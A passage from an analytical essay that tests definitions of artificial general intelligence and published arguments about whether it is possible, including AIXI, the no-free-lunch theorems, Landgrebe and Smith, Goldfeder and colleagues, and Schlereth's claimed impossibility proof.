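The environments can't all have equal weight, because there are infinitely many of them and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but a test-setter would mark that answer wrong.

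Under these weights, an agent that excels at a hard task can score lower than one that does poorly at it. For example, an environment of complexity 3 has weight 1/8, and one of complexity 10 has weight 1/1024. An agent that scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one adds about 0.113 to its total, while an agent that scores 0.5 and 1.0 adds only about 0.063. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rate the chess computer Deep Blue very low, since it did one complex thing superbly and nothing else. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

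AIXI gets the highest possible score on this measure because it gives environments these same weights when it chooses its actions. But it is not optimal in every environment. Suppose that in the left-or-right trap, the environment that rewards going left has a weight of 0.6 and the other has a weight of 0.4. AIXI goes left and averages 0.6, the highest average any policy can get, but it scores 0 in the second environment, the worst possible result.

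### Why no program can be AIXI

AIXI is mathematically well defined, but no computer program can carry out its policy. One obstacle is that K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, is not computable. Computing K would require determining which shorter programs eventually finish, which means solving the halting problem.

Leike and Hutter give a more direct proof. Suppose a program could carry out AIXI's policy. Then there could be an environment that runs a copy of this program and gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the copy would do. Once the agent does anything else, the reward is 1 at every step from then on. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some positive weight, say 0.001. AIXI receives no reward there and gradually learns to expect none, so its expected reward from continuing eventually falls below 0.001. Every observation fits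 this environment, so its weight never drops below 0.001, and deviating has an expected reward of at least that much. AIXI always takes the action with the higher expected reward, so it would deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program carries out AIXI's policy.

For any deterministic program, a similar construction produces a computable environment in which that program scores 0 and a trivial program scores 1. The environment depends on the program, so the argument does not identify a single task that all deterministic programs fail.

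The proof rules out only the exact maximum. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter show that programs can score arbitrarily close to AIXI on a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, rewards after the tenth step make up 1/1024 of the total weight. A program that stores AIXI's first ten actions for every possible history therefore scores within 0.001 of AIXI, whatever it does afterward. But no single program can compute these tables for every length, because it could then carry out AIXI's policy.

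### The choice of reference machine

Even the maximum on Legg and Hutter's measure depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine. A different machine assigns different complexities to environments, and therefore different weights. The complexities differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This adds only a limited number of mistakes in pure prediction, but the risk is greater for an agent that acts, because a single mistake can have permanent consequences.

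Leike and Hutter show how much damage the choice of reference machine can do. For any computable policy, they construct a reference machine that gives most of the weight to one environment. This environment behaves like an ordinary one while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They call the resulting weights a dogmatic prior. With their threshold set at 0.01, the punishing environment has about 99% of the weight, so AIXI expects a reward of at most 0.0099 from deviating. It therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, and never finds out whether the punishment is real. If the policy predicts only one bit in three correctly, AIXI does too, which is worse than guessing at random.

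AIXI built on one reference machine can therefore score close to the minimum when another machine supplies the weights. Conversely, for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, and any margin, some reference machine puts the policy's score within that margin of the maximum. Bennett makes the stronger claim that the choice of machine can make any software agent optimal. The proof supports this for agents with a finite lifetime, but for others it shows only that they can come arbitrarily close.

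Defenders of the measure can reply that these reference machines are unnatural, as Leike and Hutter themselves say, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, who tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another and proved that no stable weighting exists. People who agree on a reference machine can still use the measure to compare agents, but they cannot call the highest-scoring agent optimal without saying which machine they chose.

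### Optimal for its machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian argue that perfect rationality is an impossible standard, because choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time. They note that a chess program may be certain to find the right move eventually but take 10^50 times too long. They propose bounded optimality instead. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better in the given task environment.

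Unlike AIXI, a bounded-optimal program can always run on the machine in question. A computer with m bits of memory can hold at most 2^m different programs, so at least one of them must have the highest expected score in the task environment. Therefore, no impossibility theorem can rule out a system that is optimal in this sense.

The optimal program for a machine may still perform poorly. Consider a machine that must predict the endlessly repeating sequence 0, 0, 1, without seeing any of it. With one bit of memory, the machine has only two internal states, so its output must eventually stay constant or repeat every two steps. Its optimal program always outputs 0 and is right two-thirds of the time. With two bits, the machine can count to three, and its optimal program is always right. Finding the optimal program can also be very hard, since even a kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible contents.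 Russell and Subramanian construct provably optimal programs for a simple class of machines and illustrate the method with a model of an automated mail-sorting facility.

This standard can also be impossible to meet when applied to every domain separately. A machine's best chess program may use all its memory, leaving none for diagnosis. Suppose that m units of memory give a score of 1 − 2^(−m) in either domain. A machine with ten units can score 0.999 in one domain if it uses them all there, or 0.969 in both if it divides them equally, but no program can score 0.999 in both. With twenty units, an equal split gives 0.999 in each domain, against 0.999999 for a specialist. In this example, a general program always scores lower than a specialist in the specialist's domain, but the difference soon becomes too small to matter as memory increases. A definition again needs weights for the domains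 to determine which division of memory is best.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Critics of AGI often cite the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that no system can be good at everything. David Wolpert published the first versions for learning from examples in the 1990s. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, state it for a finite set of inputs and a finite set Y of possible outputs. A problem is a function that gives each input one output. The learner sees the outputs for some of the inputs and guesses the rest, and its error is the share of these unseen inputs that it gets wrong. If every possible function is equally likely, the expected error of every learner is

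(|Y| − 1) / |Y|

where |Y| is the number of possible outputs. With two outputs, every learner is wrong half the time on average.

A small case is easy to check by hand. With three inputs and two possible outputs, 0 and 1, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 functions. The learner sees the outputs for the first two inputs and must guess the third. Under Rule A, the learner guesses the same output again if the first two match, and guesses 0 if they differ. Under Rule B, the learner always guesses the opposite.

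| Outputs for inputs 1, 2 and 3 | Rule A's guess | Rule B's guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, right | 1, wrong |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, wrong | 1, right |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, right | 1, wrong |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, wrong | 1, right |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0, right | 1, wrong |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0, wrong | 1, right |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, wrong | 0, right |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, right | 0, wrong |

Each rule is right four times out of eight. The same holds for any other rule, because whatever the first two outputs are, exactly two functions fit them, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, and any guess is right for only one of them. A rule that guesses 0 with probability r is right with probability r for the function ending in 0 and 1 − r for the function ending in 1, which also averages one half.

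Equal weighting makes each output an independent coin toss, so the outputs a learner has seen contain no information about the others. Lattimore and Hutter point out that, after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would then be as likely as another blue one. Nobody believes this about the world, and changing the weights changes the result. In the small case, if the two constant functions have a weight of 1/4 each and the other six have 1/12 each, Rule A is right with probability 2/3 and Rule B with probability 1/3. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes the general point as alignment, meaning that a learner does well on unseen cases to the extent that its assumptions match the real distribution of problems.

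A related theorem covers search, where the task is to find an input with a high output by trying inputs one at a time. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint explain that when every function in a set is equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling a function's outputs among its inputs always gives a function in the set. For example, if each function is written as its outputs for three inputs, the set containing 001, 010 and 100 is closed under permutation, and any order of search finds the 1 after two tries on average. In the set containing 001, 011 and 111, which is not closed, a searcher who starts with the third input always finds a 1 on the first try. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the sets of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to be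 closed under permutation.

Lattimore and Hutter use the same reasoning to explain why the theorem does not contradict AIXI, which favours simple environments. They prove that under a similar weighting some learner beats random guessing, at least when there are enough inputs. They admit this result is "extremely weak", since it does not show that the advantage is large.

What the theorem implies for the optimal definition depends on what counts as a domain. If each of the eight functions is a separate domain, the best possible score in each is 1, and no learner reaches it in all eight. If all eight form one domain with equal weights, the best possible score is one half, and every system is optimal. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves a worst-case version of the theorem that fits the first reading. For any learner that sees examples of at most half the inputs, there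 is a task that some rule performs perfectly but on which the learner has at least a 10% chance of getting at least 10% of cases wrong. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) also favors an interpretation that does not rely on equal weights, which is that no universal method can learn from data alone, without assumptions.

That still leaves room for very capable machines. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, an explainer on a discussion forum, observes that the theorem permits an AI that writes brilliant scientific papers in every field every few minutes. *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant*, another forum post, adds that the theorem contains no limit on memory, time or money. Someone who argues that a real machine must trade one skill for another needs a limit from outside the theorem, like the one in the memory example above.

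### What LeCun and Hassabis each established

In December 2025, LeCun denied that general intelligence exists, and Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing it with universal intelligence. The Decoder reports that LeCun said people play chess badly because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play at once. He repeated his denial at a summit in India in February 2026 and added route planning and equation solving to his examples of human weaknesses. According to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he said people think they are general only because they cannot imagine problems they do not understand.

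Human weaknesses like these disprove general intelligence only if "general" means optimal, or at least free of large weaknesses. His point about imagination is a better argument, because it concerns which domains a definition includes. A list that people draw up will tend to omit problems they cannot conceive of, so a perfect score on it would not show that a system was optimal over all problems. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* reports that his later paper with Goldfeder and colleagues also cites the no-free-lunch theorem against definitions that claim true generality.

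Hassabis accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns. The theorem supports this if specialising means making assumptions about the problems ahead, but in that sense a machine with unlimited memory must specialise too. His main argument was that a general system, in the sense of a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory), can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He described both brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines.

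A system can learn chess without playing it perfectly, so LeCun's chess example does not count against this argument. But the claim about learning is too strong if it means that one learning program could learn everything computable. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence without using randomness, someone can write a second program that runs a copy of the first and always outputs the opposite of its prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, and the first program gets every bit wrong, however much time, memory and data it has. For every computable sequence, a universal machine could still run some program that predicts it. But an ordinary laptop with enough added memory could too, so this ability cannot be what makes a system generally intelligent.

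## Testing the demand to match the best human in every domain

People already achieve every score that the best-human definition requires, which is the main reason to think a machine could achieve them too. The argument has three premises:

1. Each top human score comes from a physical system, namely a person.
2. For each of these scores, some machine could do at least as well.
3. One system could combine all these separate abilities.

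If the premises are true, it is possible for a single machine to score at least h(d), the best human's expected score, in every domain d. It does not follow that anyone will build such a machine.

The argument needs the premise about combination because the machine that matches the best chess player might not be the one that matches the best doctor. The argument can therefore fail in two ways. The first is a single-domain barrier, a particular domain, such as writing novels, in which every machine falls short of the best human. The second is a joint impossibility. For each domain, some machine can match the best human, but no machine can do so in all of them. Every machine then falls short somewhere, though the domain may differ from machine to machine.

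### People as physical systems

Few people in this debate dispute that top human scores come from physical systems. Someone who believes in a non-physical soul could dispute this, but they would have to claim that the soul changes what the person does, because the score depends only on the moves played or the diagnoses given. Even Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible, accept the premise and call their position a version of "strict materialism".

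The physical system behind a human performance is often larger than a brain. A mathematician who proves 60% of a list of theorems may rely on paper, a library and decades of training, so a fair comparison allows the machine the equivalent. Some records also depend on rules rather than ability. If only people may stand for election, electoral law prevents any machine from matching the best candidate. A list of domains should leave such cases out.

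### Three senses of "could do at least as well"

The claim that some machine could match a given person can mean that a suitable program exists, that a machine of realistic size could run such a program, or that engineers could find one.

For many domains, it is easy to prove that a program matching the human champion exists. Suppose every task is a text of at most 1,000 characters, written with 30 symbols, and answers also have a length limit. A table could list the best answer the champion might give to each possible text. A program that looks up its answers in this table would score at least as well as the champion. But the table would need about 30^1000, or 10^1477, entries, far more than the around 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

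The champion's brain shows that a far smaller physical system can earn the same score. A computer of similar size still might not be able to, because brains may work in ways that computers cannot copy efficiently. Even if such a computer could, engineers might not find the right program.

AI systems have already matched the best human in some domains. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes a table, based on the levels defined by Morris and colleagues, of systems that outperform every human at a narrow task. It lists AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and the game programs AlphaZero and Stockfish. The dispute is about the remaining domains, particularly conversation and coping with unfamiliar situations.

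### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith first made their case at length in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and restated it in October 2026. They distinguish complex systems from logic systems, whose behaviour can be described by explicit equations. The parts of a complex system interact in ways that depend on context, and the system keeps evolving and has no fixed set of possible states. Human beings and their environments are complex systems in this sense.

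Landgrebe and Smith argue that no program can reproduce the behaviour that complex systems generate, including open-ended conversation and spontaneous adaptation to new situations. They reason that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, and that mathematics can model complex systems only partially and for limited purposes. In their view, more computing power would not help, because an adequate model would still be missing.

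The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long run equals the average over many separate runs. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a betting game from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average across all possible outcomes grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one win and one loss together reduce a player's wealth by 10%, since 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. A player who starts with $100 typically wins about half of 100 rounds and ends with about 50 cents, although the expected value is about $13,000.

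Machine learning picks a model that makes few errors on past data. A low error rate on past data reliably predicts a low error rate on future cases only if those cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so future cases will always include kinds missing from the training data, and good results in training do not guarantee good results on future cases.

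But non-ergodicity alone does not prevent learning. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and flips it for ever. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The process is non-ergodic, because the long-run share of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1, while the average across many repetitions of the whole procedure is 0.5. Yet a learner that watches twenty flips will almost certainly identify the coin, and can then predict 90% of flips correctly, which is the best anyone could do. The betting game is just as easy to model. Landgrebe and Smith say that it does not generalise to real complex systems, so their argument must depend on other features of those systems.

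The most important feature is probably constant change, which makes new situations unlike old ones. Learning from the past therefore does not guarantee an adequate response, but this does not prove that a machine would fail, and people also have only the past to learn from. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond adequately to such situations "without any preparation", which is what they mean by intelligence. If they are right, a physical process produces adequate responses even though nobody has a mathematical model of it. They would still need to explain why no machine could contain a process that does as well.

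### Their replies to critics

One objection to Landgrebe and Smith relies on theorems about neural networks. A large enough network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, provided the inputs stay within fixed bounds. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can therefore produce it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorems do not show that training will find this network, that inputs in nature do not stay within fixed bounds, and that a stable function may not exist.

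Their point about training is correct, but it concerns whether engineers can find the program, not whether one exists. The other two points are weaker in a domain with a fixed format, such as the text tasks described above. Those tasks have bounded inputs, and a function that takes the whole conversation so far as its input can represent a person whose answers depend on context.

Another objection, from physics, rests on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finitely realisable physical system. David Deutsch, who proposed it, showed that ordinary Turing machines cannot do this for quantum systems and described a quantum computer that could. If the principle is true and the brain is a finitely realisable physical system, a quantum computer could simulate a brain.

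Landgrebe and Smith give three replies. First, the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. Second, using it would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and of the environment they exchange energy with, and no one can measure all this. Third, an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one possible course of events, so it could not predict an open environment.

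The reply about prediction does not affect the best-human definition, because a simulated chess champion would only have to play as well as the real one, who cannot forecast the world either. The reply about measurement is stronger, but Landgrebe and Smith make a large concession with it. They say they do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are "uncomputable once known", so a suitable program may exist. Their conclusion is then that nobody could obtain the program, which is a weaker claim than that the program is mathematically impossible, as one that solves the halting problem is.

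They also reject the argument that rising test scores show machines are approaching general intelligence. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems on which the reported scores of leading systems were near 80%. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Models could also reproduce some reference solutions, which suggests they had seen the answers in training. On SWE-bench Pro, a successor that uses private code, leading models scored about 23% when it appeared in 2025, though its tasks were also longer and harder.

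Landgrebe and Smith accept that flawed tests do not support their thesis, because a bad measurement does not show that an ability is absent. But they make a testable prediction that machines will fail on material unlike their training data when tests are continually renewed. Chess programs already play well in positions that no one has recorded, but the rules of chess never change, so Landgrebe and Smith could call chess a logic system.

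### Rapaport's objection

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, rejects the claim in Landgrebe and Smith's book that engineers must emulate the human neurocognitive system to build AGI. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes emulation from simulation. An emulation does what a person does in the same way, down to the internal steps, while a simulation only has to produce the same results. Rapaport thinks AGI needs only simulation, and he quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly without understanding feathers.

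Morris and colleagues define AGI similarly. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of their paper lists "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes" as the first of their six principles. The best-human definition also depends only on scores, so a machine can match the best doctor even if it reasons nothing like one.

Rapaport also questions the word "impossible". In his view, Landgrebe and Smith show at most that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems, but claim that no mathematics ever could. A proof of the stronger claim would derive a contradiction, as the proof that the halting problem is undecidable does, and their book contains no such proof. It appeals to the authority of the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg, citing them as having ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics.

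He also argues that a model can be useful without being complete, since every model leaves things out and people too act on partial knowledge. A self-driving car does not need a mathematical guarantee of safety if it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand a perfect copy, and their 2026 paper puts more weight on reliability in changing conditions than on exactness. But the comparison with human drivers also counters the demand for reliability, because people too make more mistakes when conditions change.

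However, Rapaport defends a lower standard than the best-human definition. He says AGI only has to come within the range of human intelligence, so a machine as good as an average driver would qualify. A partial model might reach that level and still fall short of the best driver. The amount of error a machine can make and still match the best human is o(d) − h(d), the gap between the best possible score and the best human's. Rapaport's argument works well where that gap is large, but less well where the best human is nearly optimal.

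Landgrebe and Smith therefore still have to name a domain and show that every machine's expected score in it must stay below the best human's. Rapaport and others who think AGI is possible have to show that partial models can match the best people, not just typical ones, including over long periods in which conditions change. Success in chess and in predicting protein structure supports their claim in those domains but does not prove it for every domain on a long list.

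### Combining specialists in one system

Suppose that machines can match each human record separately. The simplest way to match them all is a combination of specialists, which works in four steps:

1. Engineers list the domains and build a component for each one that scores at least h(d) there.
2. They add a router, a program that reads each task and identifies its domain.
3. The router passes the task to the component for that domain.
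4. The component does the task, and the system returns its answer unchanged.

If the router always picks the right specialist and each component has the resources it needs, the whole system scores the same in each domain as the specialist for that domain. The system therefore meets the best-human definition, which doesn't require the same part of a system to do every task.

The construction depends on three conditions. The number of domains must be finite, because no finite machine can store infinitely many separate components. The router must recognise from each task which domain it belongs to. And the machine must have enough memory and time. The storage needed grows with the number of domains, but usually not prohibitively. For example, a thousand one-terabyte components would fit on fifty 20-terabyte drives. Only one component has to run at a time, so the computation needed for each task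 need not grow in the same way.

A combination of this kind may seem too mechanical to count as general intelligence, since it cannot handle a domain its builders left out. This is a reason to include learning among the domains. If one domain is learning an unfamiliar game in an hour, one component has to do that as well as the fastest human learner.

### How the combination can fail

Routing errors lower the system's score. Suppose the medical component diagnoses 90% of cases correctly, the best doctor diagnoses 88% correctly, and any case sent to the wrong component gets a wrong answer. If the router misdirects 2% of cases, the system scores 0.98 × 90% = 88.2%, still above the doctor. If it misdirects 3%, the system scores 87.3% and falls below the doctor. A component that only equals the best human leaves no room for routing errors. Where the best human is already optimal, no component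 can do better, so the router can't make any error that lowers the score.

Some tasks span several domains. Planning a hospital requires medicine, engineering and finance, so a single specialist would plan it poorly. Engineers could treat each combination of domains as a domain with its own component, but ten domains already have 1,013 combinations of two or more. They could instead let components exchange partial results, but they would then have to design how the components communicate, and the system would no longer get its score simply by copying a specialist's.

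Routing also takes time. If the definition allows an hour per task and the router uses a minute, the specialist has 59 minutes to do what the best human does in 60. This matters only when the specialist needs nearly the full hour.

The most serious failure occurs when no one can tell two domains apart in advance. Suppose diseases X and Y leave identical written records, and the definition treats the cases of each as a separate domain. Ana always diagnoses X and Ben always diagnoses Y, so the best human score is 1 in each domain. A system can't match both scores because, as in the left-or-right trap, it lacks the information to choose correctly. Even the best-human definition is then impossible to meet. Merging the two domains solves the problem. If 70% of the cases are X, the best possible score is 0.70, which a person or a machine can get by always answering X.

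### Armstrong's worry about generalists

In a 2014 forum post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong raised the broader doubt that a generalist might always be "pitifully inadequate" compared with a specialist. He considered networks of specialists the obvious answer, but doubted that very different abilities would connect easily, noting that people and computers already have trouble working together.

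Armstrong gave an invented example with three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100. A system's power is the product of its three scores. Suppose the following systems take equal effort to build:

| Scores | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

The specialist is the most powerful, even though multiplying the scores favours balance. Armstrong then supposed that combining (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) in one brain would give only (21, 21, 5). That combination has a power of 2,205, less than either specialist alone.

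That last figure is an assumption. A router would avoid the loss on single-domain tasks by sending social tasks to one component and spatial tasks to the other, so the pair would score (100, 100, 5). The worry is more convincing for tasks that need both abilities at once. A commenter pointed out that the weighted majority algorithm, which takes a vote among predictors weighted by their past accuracy, already combines experts optimally. The reply was that this combines experts on the same question, and the hard problem is connecting, for example, a social program with one that predicts the stock market. Another commenter gave the example of Columbus, who had to divide his time between courting royalty, inspecting ships and testing the crew, when a specialist in any one of these would not know how much time the others deserve.

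Armstrong still thought general intelligence possible. Part of his evidence was that AI had made great progress in narrow areas and very little in general ones. That was a fair description in 2014 but is now out of date. *From AGI to ASI* describes current models as already superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough to count as AGI.

### The finite-resources objection

In February 2026, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv made the case against generality in more detail. Goldfeder and colleagues propose three tests for a definition of AGI. It must be feasible, meaning achievable in theory. It must be consistent, so a definition that claims generality may not cover only some tasks. And it must be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They apply these tests in a table that gives one fault for each definition:

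| Definition | Fault | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: match a well-educated adult | Not consistent | Human cognition is not general |
| Hassabis: do nearly any cognitive task humans can | Not consistent | Limited to humans and to cognitive tasks |
| Chollet: efficiency at acquiring skills | Not consistent | Chollet calls human cognition general only "in a limited sense" |
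| OpenAI's charter, credited to Morris and colleagues | Not consistent | Covers only work of economic value |
| OpenAI's charter, credited to OpenAI | Not assessable | Needs an ever-growing set of tests |
| Morris and colleagues: a wide range of tasks at or above human level | Not feasible | Finite resources |
| Legg and Hutter: achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible | Finite resources |

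The charter's definition appears twice with different faults. According to the table's note, some definitions have several faults, and the table highlights only one for each.

The objection relevant to the best-human definition is that it is "not feasible". It is true that finite energy cannot cover infinitely many tasks, but Morris and colleagues require only most of the cognitive tasks that people do, and the best-human definition can also use a finite list. If resources are split equally among 1,000 domains, each gets a thousandth, and whether that is enough depends on how much each domain needs.

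Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a specialist would beat a generalist with the same resources. Even if this is always true, the best-human definition compares the machine with people, not with specialised machines. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that writing a program that plays chess much better than Carlsen is "not particularly difficult". A general system could therefore play worse than the best chess program and still outplay every human.

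They add that planning problems become intractable in the worst case, so a system that works in arbitrary environments cannot be expected to do so with little computation. But people face the same worst cases and set their records without solving them. In a passage quoted in *Human ≠ AGI*, Chollet similarly separates tasks that someone could practically tackle in our universe from "any task at all", which is what the no-free-lunch theorem covers.

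### Whether breadth costs performance

Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training one network on many tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. But when tasks compete for the network's capacity or pull its settings in different directions, performance can fall, an effect known as negative transfer. Their example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, which was built and trained for one scientific problem. They expect an AI that folds both proteins and laundry to fold proteins less well than a specialist.

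Goldfeder and colleagues make an exception for systems that recover specialisation internally through routing, modules or dedicated submodels. Some large models already do this by sending each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. The researchers take such designs as evidence that uniform networks have limits. But these designs also combine specialists within a larger system, an approach the researchers recommend. Their objection to breadth therefore applies more to a single undivided network than to a system as a whole.

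The studies they cite on negative transfer and routing date from 2017 and 2022, before the present generation of general-purpose models. Hendrycks and colleagues' more recent comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5 gives mild evidence to the contrary. GPT-5, the broader model, scored higher in seven of the ten domains and lower in none. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of breadth, because the two models differ in many ways and the scores are coarse. A direct test would train one system on a single domain and another on many, with the same total resources, and compare them in that domain. It would then give the broad system more resources to see whether the gap closes. If it does, breadth increases the resources needed to match the best humans but does not make matching them impossible.

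### What the human records cost

People with finite brains set all the human records, so being finite does not by itself prevent a system from matching them. For 1,000 domains, there are at most 1,000 record holders, ignoring ties, and at about 20 watts each, their brains together use only about 20 kilowatts.

This does not settle what one machine can do, because computers may need far more energy than brains for the same work. The 20-kilowatt figure also leaves out what it took to produce the champions. If each trained for 20 years, 1,000 of them needed 20,000 years of learning in total, and they came from a population of billions, many of whom tried and did less well. A machine's developers would need some equivalent of that training and search, though they could copy the result afterwards.

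People also keep their skills in separate brains, so one person's skill at chess cannot interfere with another's skill at medicine. A combination of specialists has the same advantage, but a single shared network does not. The range of skills found across humanity is therefore not evidence that one such network could hold them all at once.

Matching the best individual in every domain is also different from matching people who work in teams. *From AGI to ASI* uses a separate term, artificial superintelligence, for a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks.

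### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with a goal they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. It does not have to be good at every task at once. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills, and expect progress to come from systems that learn from unlabelled data and build internal models of how the world works.

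Read literally, this goal is impossible, because no system can outperform the best humans at noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. The abstract limits the goal to "anything important", which may exclude such games, but the paper does not define importance or utility. Speed of learning is also no easier to measure than performance until someone chooses the tasks, starting knowledge and target level. The complaint that OpenAI's definition needs an ever-growing set of tests also applies to this goal.

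If SAI is achievable, meeting the best-human definition probably is too, at least for a finite list of separate, recognisable domains. Engineers could let an SAI learn the first domain until it matched the best human, save a copy, and start again from the original for the next domain. A router could then choose among the saved specialists. Storage would grow with the length of the list, and this method wouldn't solve the problems of domains that can't be told apart or tasks that span several domains.

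## Checking four published impossibility proofs

The theorem in an impossibility paper can be correct and still have no bearing on the definition of AGI in the paper's introduction. Five questions catch most mismatches:

1. Which definition of AGI does the paper state?
2. Which standard does the theorem use?
3. Does one domain defeat every system, or can each system fail in a different one?
4. What does the proof assume?
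5. Would the same proof apply to a human?

Some papers define AGI by human performance but prove only that machines fall short of the optimum, which may still leave machines above the best human. It also matters whether a theorem shows that every machine fails in one particular domain or only that no single machine can succeed in all domains. In the second case, another system may succeed where the first one failed. Whether a proof also applies to humans matters because people set the human scores. If it limits people in the same way, it cannot by itself show that machines must do worse than people.

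### Schlereth and the optimal answer

In *The Infinite Choice Barrier* (2025), a self-published paper announced on a forum under the name "mmschlereth", Max Schlereth argues that AGI is "provably impossible". Schlereth defines AGI as an algorithmic system that can perform every cognitive task at or above human level. The main theorem concerns a program π that answers every problem x in some infinite set. For any ε > 0, it claims, the set contains a problem for which

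Loss(π(x), Φ(x)) ≥ ε

Here Φ(x) is the optimal answer to x, and the loss measures how far the program's answer is from it.

The theorem does not refer to people, although the definition does. A program can miss the optimal answer and still do better than the best human, as Stockfish does in chess. To reach a conclusion about human-level AGI, Schlereth would have to show that people get closer to Φ(x) than any program can.

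The theorem is also false as stated. If a right answer has a loss of 0 and a wrong one a loss of 1, every answer is within 2 of the optimal one, so the claim fails for ε = 2. Limiting the claim to small values of ε does not fix the proof, which misuses Rice's theorem. Rice's theorem generalises the undecidability of the halting problem to other properties of what programs do, such as finishing on every input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine from the text of every program whether that program has it. Schlereth applies this to the property of staying within ε of the optimal answer on every problem, and wrongly concludes that no program has it.

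It does not follow from Rice's theorem that no program stays within ε of the optimum everywhere. Many programs finish on every input, although no program can identify all of them. The theorem applies only to properties that at least one program has, so if no program stayed within ε of the optimum everywhere, the theorem would not apply and the inference would lose its premise.

A counterexample can even meet Schlereth's condition that no program can list all the problems in the set. One such set is the set of all programs that run forever. If the task is to say whether the text of one of these programs has an even number of characters, a short program that counts the characters is right every time.

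Schlereth claims three more limits. One is that a system with a finite set of symbols cannot invent new concepts, so a machine taught Newtonian physics could never arrive at relative time. But a finite alphabet can spell out infinitely many new definitions, and Einstein explained relativity in existing letters and mathematical symbols. Another claimed limit is that a program cannot leave its own framework of rules, but programs can write and run other programs that follow different rules.

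The last limit is statistical. Schlereth concludes that learning must fail in domains where extreme outcomes are so common that the average is infinite. But a program can still learn some things about such a domain from data. For example, if the chance of an outcome above x is 1/x for every x of at least 1, the average is infinite, but a program can learn that half of all outcomes are below 2.

Schlereth thinks people escape these limits because they make decisions where an algorithm would keep computing, but accepts that their decisions may be wrong. A program with a time limit can also stop and give an answer that may be wrong. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect people to score higher than such a program.

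### Van Rooij and colleagues on learning from human behaviour

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues present a more substantial theorem in their peer-reviewed 2024 paper, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that the computation needed grows too fast for any realistic machine. They want cognitive scientists to treat AI models as tools for building theories, not as attempts to remake the mind.

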